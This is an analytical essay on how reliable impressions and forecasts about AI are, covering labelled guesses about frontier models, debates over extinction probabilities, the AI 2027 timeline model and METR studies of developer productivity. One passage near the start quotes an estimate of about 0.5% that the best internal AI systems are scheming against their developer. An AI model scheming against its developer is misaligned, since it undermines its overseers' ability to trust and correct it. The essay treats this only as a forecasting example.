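He began by warning that he would mostly give his best guesses, without arguing for them or explaining how confident he was, and that some would certainly be wrong. He tried to mark the more speculative claims with phrases like "I guess" or "I expect", but said he might have missed some. Readers therefore knew that the list was mostly best guesses, but often couldn't tell how far to trust a particular item. For instance, he gave no range for his estimates of the engineering speed-up, which were 1.6-fold and, for the start of the year, 1.4-fold.

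He explained other guesses much more fully. For example, he estimated that AI accounted for around 0.5% of US GDP, not counting investment, and showed the calculation in a footnote. He took $100 billion of yearly AI revenue (which he said he hadn't thought about carefully), assumed that the total effect on GDP was three times as large and 65% of it fell in the United States, and divided by a GDP of $31.4 trillion. These figures actually give 0.62%. Readers who think the multiplier should be 2 can substitute it and get about 0.4%.

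He gave probabilities for some claims. He put the chance that the best internal systems were scheming against their developer in a moderately coherent way at perhaps 0.5%, and added that he could probably lower this if he knew more about how a company had trained and tested its model. That addition is about the estimate's resilience, or how much it might change with more evidence. He can expect the number to fall without lowering it now, because the estimate can be an average over what he might find. If there were a 98% chance that a closer look would lower it to 0.1% and a 2% chance that it would raise it to 20%, the right estimate today would be about 0.5%.

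Shortly after he published the list, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt decided to leave the post as it was and put his new views in a comment that he linked from the top. (On the forum copy he did later edit one figure, halving his guess at the computing power that Anthropic had used to train Mythos.) Because he kept the old numbers in place, readers can see how far he moved, as they can in the comments that Redwood Research's post received on the forum:

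| Quantity | Original guess | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering speed-up at Anthropic | 1.6 times | about 1.75 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress overall | 1.15 to 1.2 times | about 1.2 times |
| 80% time horizon of the best internal models | a bit below 2 hours | about 2.5 hours, then about 3.5 |
| Length of internal task on which AI matches an Anthropic engineer half the time | about 5 hours | about 6.5 hours |

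Greenblatt thought he had been roughly right about Mythos but had failed to adjust his other numbers to match. He believed that before the announcement he would have guessed Mythos was five to nine months of progress ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and it now looked like about eight. He hadn't written that guess down, so he told readers to discount his claim. This was an unusually honest way to handle hindsight, though it would have been better to include the guess in the original post.

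METR later put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is more than an hour above Greenblatt's original guess, and over one and a half times as high. His revised guesses fell on either side of it, and the 3.5-hour one came from extrapolating the model's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since he never gave a range, nobody can tell whether 3 hours 6 minutes should have surprised him in early April. Saying that he expected the number to move a lot once he saw the new model's scores would have been accurate, and more useful to readers than "I expect".

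Greenblatt's 60% forecast about AI hacking had a six-month window that ended at the start of October 2026. He had described the attack in some detail but hadn't said who would judge the result, and his list of targets ended in "etc". A commenter asked whether it counted that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had recently used a simple set-up to find a serious vulnerability in Linux. Greenblatt replied that the set-up was simple enough, but he wasn't sure the target qualified. He also seems to have raised the forecast to about 80%, while noting that it had become messy to judge. He thought an AI might have been able to carry out the attack when Mythos finished training but not later. For this claim, the disclaimer didn't make up for the unclear resolution criteria, which he could have fixed in two more sentences by naming a judge and completing the list.

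### Objections to labels

Critics worry that labels give authors permission to be lazy. Zuegel agrees that they do, and defends that permission. She admits that she began using labels as a "hack" to publish half-finished ideas, and she labelled her own defence as a dictated draft that she had read over once. She argues that more polish would have brought little benefit, and that readers who know how much effort went into a piece won't be indignant about gaps. When authors show how they reached a conclusion, readers can find the step they disagree with. Authors can also try out an odd idea without staking their identity on it, which makes it easier to drop later. A commenter on *Epistemic Effort* made the related point that people who don't want to read musings can skip posts labelled that way.

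Whether this defence works depends on what the author would have done without the label. Zuegel would have left her Singapore essay in its folder, so readers could only gain. But an author who would otherwise have spent another day checking figures on AI spending may now write "rough thoughts" and publish the errors. Readers who see the label know to expect errors, but the label doesn't help them find any. It also becomes less useful as more people copy the post's claims without its first line. *Epistemic status* warns that readers often accept an author's conclusions despite the note.

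Newcomers may not understand the phrase "epistemic status". *Epistemic status* suggests linking the phrase to an explanation. One of its readers suggested simply writing "How sure I am of this" instead.

Readers can't compare free-text notes, and this problem is harder to fix. *Epistemic status* collects examples in which one author cites 40 hours of research, another cites five consulting projects and a third cites "Divine revelation". Most of the examples express a lot of uncertainty, and *Epistemic status* calls for more posts in which people commit to their beliefs. If nearly everyone calls their thoughts tentative, readers can't use the word to tell a wild guess from a view the author would bet on.

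A critic of *Epistemic Effort* proposed that authors instead say how hard it would be to show that they were wrong, on a scale from "trivial" to "never". Anthropic or OpenAI could easily check the engineer's report about her team against internal records, but anyone else would find it very hard to check. Readers could use this scale to compare posts, but they would still need probabilities and outcomes to judge how likely an author is to be right. Even if an author honestly writes "fairly confident" above fifty posts about AI, readers can't tell how often the claims came true.

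## The view that neither impressions nor AI timelines deserve much trust

Labels show readers how sure an author feels, and a scored record of past predictions would show how reliable that feeling is. Some critics think neither helps with the largest questions about AI. In their view, "a 10% chance of human extinction by 2070" is still an impression, and stating it as a number mostly hides this.

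A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a tested theory, or showing a good record on similar questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that nobody can do any of these for extinction caused by AI.

### Numbers without a reference class

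An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Another insurer might pick a different set of drivers and get an estimate 20% higher, which is close enough for selling insurance. Tetlock thinks forecasters can use reference classes even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

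Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasting from similar past events may work in geopolitics. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as many computations as a human brain. This assumption is much less certain, and it has no bearing on whether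 people would lose control of the system.

Without cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The experts' median was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

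We can't tell which group to believe from their track records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. We would need roughly a trillion forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score better under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

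These figures are too high for a fair comparison because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions and so have different luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only when the true probability was below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. The conclusion still holds, because no human forecaster has a record anywhere near that long.

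Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this argument to milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects. They accept that someone who has predicted several of these well will probably predict the next ones well too, but they object that the clearly defined milestones mean little. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question would be settled by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think can't even show whether AI will replace workers. In September 2025 they added, in AI as Normal Technology, that people might not be able to tell whether someone had built AGI even after the fact. They would rather put the effort into measuring what AI does now.

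They were equally unimpressed by informal updates. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their work surged, and they said the new readers might have misunderstood it. Their thesis is that AI will change society slowly even if its capabilities keep growing fast, so one weak release shouldn't make it more convincing. They asked how good someone's evidence could be if a single product changed that person's view of where AI was heading.

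According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), timelines shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of the year they were longer than before those models came out. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* then described another "vibe shift", citing growth in AI companies' revenue and METR's graph, among other things. Careful forecasters should also change direction when the evidence does, so these swings don't prove that people were following a mood. But someone who read only the latest update would have come away with quite different dates depending on when they read it.

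### Declining to give a number

The usual reply is that governments have to decide something, and a probability at least makes their reasoning visible. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman works at Metaculus, which publishes such probabilities.

A rough estimate of risk helps with some decisions and not others. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost one ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe. It would be worth buying at any risk above 0.02%, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is nearer 0.38% or 3%. If the safeguard cost a hundredth as much as the catastrophe, the threshold would be 2%, and the choice would depend on whether the government believed the forecasters who estimated 0.38% or those who estimated 3%. Narayanan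 and Kapoor are mainly worried about costly measures like the second, such as restricting the development of AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments choose policies that help under a wide range of risk estimates, including estimates that the risk is negligible. In May 2026 they wrote that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, especially when a less restrictive option exists. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that it can absorb misuse of AI.

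This still relies on an estimate, because anyone who thinks resilience is enough must believe that disasters too large or sudden for it are fairly unlikely. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. He asked how its two authors could be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. And if a policy should still be worthwhile when the risk is negligible, shouldn't it also be worthwhile when the risk is high?

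I think Englander is right that declining to give a number isn't neutral. But his reply gives no reason to trust 3% over 0.38%. It also doesn't address the political argument that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and that "a forecaster's intuition" is a poor one.

### How one assumption moved the date

A detailed model can look like a better justification. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *AI 2027* presented that year as plausible and backed it with a simulation of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. It defined this as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

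Two months later titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the simulation in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simpler of the simulation's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough to imply a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of human work, and his fellow forecaster put it at a month and a half. The starting horizon was 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

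The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ)/*a*. However large *n* becomes, this total never exceeds *T*/*a*, which here is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. So on this curve the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting length.

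The table applies the formula to different values of *a*, counting about 167 working hours in a month. It leaves out the model's other steps, such as the extra speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
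| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Going from 0% to 10% halves the wait for ten-year tasks, from about six years to about three. It also reduces the effect of the forecasters' biggest disagreement. Their thresholds differed by a factor of 80, which changes the wait by more than two years at 0% but only eight months at 10%. The original model fixed this percentage at 10, with no uncertainty, and titotal could find no explanation for the choice. When a Reddit user started the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median arrival slipped to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

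titotal found other problems:

- The "exponential" curve also bent upwards, because the model added a growing speed-up from AI research tools to every curve. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the effect of such tools at 3% to 30%.
- The forecasters' preferred method began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The simulation never used the fit. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
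- A graph that the team had shared as its prediction didn't come from the model.

titotal fitted six curves to the only 11 data points available, each time with a plausible reason for ignoring some of them. The resulting forecasts for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from under a year to never, and one was ten years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in the comments. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the errors, promised to correct the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. Lifland had already revised the model, putting uncertainty on the 10% and moving the median dates to 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. (The AI Futures Project published a further revision that December.)

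They did not accept that a model should include only what people have measured. AI may well speed up AI research, and a forecaster who leaves this out for lack of data is in effect assuming that the speedup is zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agreed that titotal's demand for a close match with past data sometimes went too far. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique, and its author had independently put the chance of superexponential growth at about zero, but it still defended using models like the AI 2027 one.

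This answers the general complaint about intuitive parameters, since even a plain exponential curve involves a judgement that the doubling time won't change, but not the one about this particular curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo called their choice of function "fairly arbitrary", and said that without built-in acceleration, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though the probability would still be above 10% on their other assumptions.

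One commenter objected that if the result depends so heavily on parameters chosen because they feel right, the authors might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Another replied that the authors had formed their view of AI on broader grounds and used the model only to check that it didn't clash with reasonable assumptions about trends. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent, but said the modelling had also changed his dates and Kokotajlo's, moving Kokotajlo's later, to 2028.

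The check was too easy to pass, though, because forecasts of 2027 and 2035 can both be matched with a curve that fits 11 points. The model showed that 2027 was compatible with the data, but the reason to think it likely was the modellers' judgement. Readers who trusted that judgement could reasonably give the date some weight, as long as they didn't count the simulation as separate evidence.

### Who speaks and which arguments spread

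In the discussion after the critique, Lifland said he might add a prominent warning that the forecast relied on intuitive parameters. He was hesitant, partly because he feared that readers outside his community would then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted that he might be rationalising. His hesitation shows how someone who sincerely believes a forecast can have a reason to make it look firmer.

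Readers also have to consider who bothers to argue. Sempere, who is uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, thinks that a small, clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. His *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* quotes a discussion in his forecasting group that compares this to Christian apologetics. Apologists can answer every common objection, partly because people who find the subject unconvincing do something else instead of writing down their best objections.

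He adds that newcomers each have their own reason for doubt, so an advocate can answer them one by one. Suppose the advocate's arguments justify odds of 3 to 1 that AI will be catastrophic, or 75%, and ten doubters each know a different objection that should cut those odds by a fifth. A doubter who weighs only their own objection ends up at 2.4 to 1, or 71%, so the advocate seems to win all ten conversations. Someone who weighed all ten objections together would reach about 0.32 to 1, or 24%.

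This makes winning most of the arguments weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong. As a member of Sempere's group points out, defenders of evolution also have long lists of ready answers to creationists. Sempere's doubts lowered his estimate of the chance of doom, but he still puts it at about 10%.

AI timelines also depend on who is asked. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* notes that the median date for AGI moves past 2045 when the estimates come from AI experts or superforecasters instead of users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI is common. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even forecasters lean towards worry, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

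Company leaders have more direct reasons to favour particular impressions. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* identifies no other AI company with an official timeline. A forecast like this can help a company attract money and staff, and it gives officials a reason to listen to the company. It may also lead to regulation, and embarrass the company if the date passes without such a system. The company's investors gain if others expect rapid progress, at least until they sell, while anyone betting against its shares gains from talk of a slowdown.

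Demonstrations by companies need the same care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't released the prompt, code or logs. Google also hadn't checked whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. They called the announcement "effectively a press release", but thought it added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. Google had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but the agents may still have done much of what it claimed.

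Critics have something to gain too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay *AI as Normal Technology* as the most influential thing either of them has done. They renamed their newsletter after it and are expanding it into a book for 2027, so they would now lose a lot by concluding that AI isn't a normal technology. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes a pressure on forecasters to tone down predictions that would otherwise sound too absurd to believe.

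Almost everyone who speaks about AI has some such motive, so rejecting everyone who has one would leave readers with few sources. Motives matter most when only the speaker can see the evidence, as with Google's logs, and less when a claim comes with a date, because others can check it. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave no date, and "meaningfully" leaves them room to dispute a bad result. In November 2025, Kapoor and others from both camps did give dates, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. They agreed that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028, but that AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

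## How accurate people are about what AI does for them

Even people who use AI every day have to estimate how much it speeds up a piece of work, because they do the work only once and don't see how long it would have taken without AI. Authors put "I use coding agents daily" at the top of a post because daily use seems to qualify them to say how much AI helps, but it doesn't give them that comparison.

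An experiment can supply the missing comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial that they ran at METR with the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 developers who took part worked on large open-source projects, meaning software that anyone may read and help to improve. On average they had contributed to their project for five years. The trial went as follows:

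1. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it.
2. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. If the draw allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developers noted how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

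They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Because they had described the tasks before the draw, they could not appear more productive just by using AI to write more code or split the work into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). For a task that takes an hour without AI, this is like believing they had taken 48 minutes when they had taken about 71.

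Outside experts did even worse. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted time savings of 39% and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers' predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. They had reported the time for each task themselves, and those reports, combined with random assignment of the tasks, contradicted their overall impression.

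METR's screen recordings suggest why the developers were slower with AI. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and doing it by hand. The slowdown seemed worse on tasks the developers already knew well, where they needed less help.

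The false impression probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers could choose not to use AI, so anyone who had noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

This result covers early-2025 tools and experts working on code they knew thoroughly. Becker and colleagues say it would be consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The result also doesn't show that the developers misjudged what AI could do. METR had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out parts such as documentation and important tests. A developer could correctly observe that AI had solved the main problem and still be wrong to think this had saved time.

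### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026) noted in *METR's developer productivity research* that some posts still presented the 18% as an established boost.

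METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. This could happen at three points:

- **Joining.** A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who refused to take part were probably the ones who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing cheaper.
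- **Choosing tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.
- **Finishing.** Some developers were less likely to complete a task if the draw ruled out AI, and one completed none of these. If people give up on the tasks that drag on without AI, the ones they finish make working without it look quicker than it is.

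Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, so the true average saving is 27.5%. She submits to a study all five tasks where AI saves 5%, but only one where it saves 50%. A random draw from those six tasks can only measure their average saving, 12.5%. Recruiting a thousand developers like her would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 27.5%.

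The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt this. If their guesses were worthless, AI would speed up the tasks they held back no more than the rest. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. So the developers' guesses seem to have had some value, though TFD picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and did not calculate margins of error. TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions that favoured a large effect, and got a speed-up of about 20%.

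Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence for how much the gain from AI had grown since early 2025. It still thought it likely that developers now gained more, based on conversations with them, though its first trial had shown that kind of evidence to be unreliable.

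### Saving time on work you wouldn't otherwise have done

Even someone who knows exactly how long every task takes can give very different answers about how much AI helps, depending on the question. Greenblatt estimates an uplift of 3 to 20 times for time saved and 1.6 times for value, and both estimates can be true of the same engineer.

Suppose she works 40 hours a week, and before AI she spent all of them on her company's main product. AI makes her 1.5 times as fast at that work and 20 times as fast at building dashboards (pages of charts for her colleagues), which she never used to bother with. She now spends 32 hours a week on the product and 8 on dashboards.

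| Work | Hours she spends now | Hours it would take without AI | Value, in hours of her old product work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| Dashboards | 8 | 160 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 208 | 64 |

If asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully say 5.2 times as long, or 208 hours instead of 40. But the work is worth only 1.6 times what she used to produce, because nobody at the company would have paid for 160 hours of dashboard-building. To produce the same value without AI, she would need to do 64 hours' worth of her old work in 40.

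Eight hours on dashboards are a good use of her time, because they produce as much value as 16 hours of product work did before AI. Eight more hours on the product would produce only as much as 12 of those hours. Redwood Research notes that people call such jobs "Cadillac tasks", meaning lower-value work that they take on because AI has made it quick.

If she did only her old work, she would finish it 1.5 times as fast, which is a third measure of how much AI helps her. METR (2026) argues that the gain on old tasks is generally the lowest of the three figures, the gain in value is in the middle, and the gain on new tasks is the highest. Economists have long known a similar result about prices. If flights become cheap and people fly more, last year's shopping basket understates how much better off they are, and this year's basket overstates it. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026)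 sets out the mathematics for tasks.

The gap between these measures grows quickly as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day equally between writing documents and writing code changes, and the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes. If AI makes the code changes five times as fast, the engineer is 67% faster on the mix of tasks they did before AI and 200% faster on the mix they do with it, while the value of the day rises by 124%.

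METR's ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know this and used AI on work where it slowed them down. Someone who makes this mistake and also moves into low-value tasks could report a large gain while producing less than before.

### What users reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was that AI made their work three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The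 median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

This is the pattern to expect if people have moved towards tasks that AI speeds up. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. The differences among the answers about value are harder to explain. METR designed two of the questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed.

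Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who finish a long survey on AI may have unusually strong views about it. METR's own staff responded at a much higher rate and reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had lowered their estimates towards the truth. But they may instead have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work.

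METR then examined the answers of the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public results, and METR was confident that both had overstated the value. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The other two hadn't given enough detail to judge. METR could not clearly confirm any of the tenfold claims, but seven answers aren't enough to tell how much the typical respondent exaggerated.

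Respondents also looked back to March 2025, in the middle of the first trial, and estimated that their gain in value then was 1.3 times. The developers in the trial had expected to save 24% of their time, a speed-up of 1.32 times, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Their logs implied that they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, which is a slowdown. The survey's figure is therefore close to what the trial's developers believed and far from what their logs implied.

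The survey respondents might still be right about themselves. They were a much more varied group than the developers, and AI may have helped a doctoral student in early 2025 while it slowed down an expert who knew the code. They were also judging value, while the trial measured time. METR thinks the two were probably close in the trial, though, because the developers hadn't changed which tasks they did. If the respondents were making the same mistake as the developers, another year of using AI had not corrected it.

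Users sometimes estimate smaller benefits than other methods do. In another study, METR analysed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions run by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR compared this with the time that staff had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another. When METR asked several of the staff how much time they had saved on particular days, all of them gave lower figures than this method produced.

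The staff were probably closer to the truth. METR compared the model's time estimates with 34 human ones, and the model's were longer in most cases. The estimates also counted a task as successful if the user left without complaining. One person reviewed eight of their own code changes and judged that about 47% of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI. METR therefore treats the range as a rough upper limit. Even an accurate figure would apply only to part of the day. For example, someone who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

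### Checks that don't depend on anyone's impression

Company records can also be used to measure AI's effect, though it is harder to tell what caused a change when people aren't randomly assigned to use the tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, after the company made Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI more widely available. They counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have passed review and become part of the product. They used the records of engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many the early adopters would have merged without the tools. The early adopters merged 24% more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

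The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and, as expected, found no effect. But people who try a new tool in its first week may be the ones who stand to gain most from it. A merged pull request can also be trivial, and the three researchers work for a company that sells these tools.

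The 24% gain isn't directly comparable with the survey's doubling of value, because it covers only what the new tools added for Microsoft engineers who had already used other AI coding tools for years. Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected comments from 609 people who had attended an internal event, and many were enthusiastic, but they report no average estimate to compare with the measured gain.

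Anthropic reported a much larger change in output, with its contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much more research this represents (Kwa, 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would then mean about 2.8 times as much research.

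This assumes that each new line is as useful as an old one, which is doubtful. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines for comparable work when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps most with less important code, Kwa's model gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain in research output. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Still, the calculation starts from a count of code rather than anyone's feelings, and it makes a doubling of value look plausible for some researchers at Anthropic.

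Across the wider literature, people's opinions of AI's effect are somewhat more positive than the measurements. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023. In the 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity, 71% of results based on perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. The difference was statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because many results came from the same studies. The perceptions and objective measures also often came from different people, so differences in participants and their tasks could in principle explain most of the gap.

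The wording of surveys may explain some of it. Many studies ask developers whether they agree that AI has improved their productivity. Someone who disagrees might have seen no change or become slower, and the researchers can't tell which. So these surveys can miss a slowdown even if everyone answers accurately.

The developers also had criticisms of AI. Five of the eight results about the quality of the tools were negative, mostly because of wrong answers. People can distrust what an AI produces and still believe it saves them time. The 2025 trial suggests they can underestimate how long checking its output takes.

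### Direction, size and timing

A person's impression of what AI does for them has a direction (AI helps), a size (it doubles what I get done) and a timing (it started to help in the spring).

The claim that AI helps them is the part of users' reports most likely to be right today, since the Microsoft data and the point estimates in METR's second experiment both support it. But developers were just as sure of this in early 2025, when METR found that they were wrong. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that AI helps them now, and readers have to rely on the measurements.

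People's estimates of the size of the benefit are much less reliable. The same survey respondents gave a median of 3x or 1.4x depending on the question, and those answers may also be inaccurate. Someone who hears "AI has made me five times as productive" could ask which tasks the speaker would drop without AI. If the speaker would drop half of them, the gain in value is probably well below fivefold.

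Researchers have hardly tested whether people's impressions change when their measured speed does. That would require recording both several times, and METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would provide the impressions. Slight evidence suggests that people judge changes better than levels. Survey respondents thought that AI's contribution had grown from 1.3 times to 2 times between March 2025 and March 2026, an increase of about 1.5 times. In METR's trials, developers first took 19% more time with AI, and returning developers later took 18% less, which is also an improvement of nearly 1.5 times. Respondents may therefore have had the starting point wrong and the improvement about right. This could easily be a coincidence, because the 18% figure is based on ten developers and has a wide margin of error, and the new recruits gained much less.

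People who correctly notice that they have become faster may still be wrong about why. Greenblatt attributed the growth in engineers' speed-up during early 2026 partly to better models and partly to better tools and people learning how to use them. An engineer who learns to run three agents at once will feel that AI has improved, even if she is using the same model as the month before.

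## How well dated forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasters have also misjudged the pace of AI, but they wrote down their numbers in advance, so other people can see how far off they were and in which direction.

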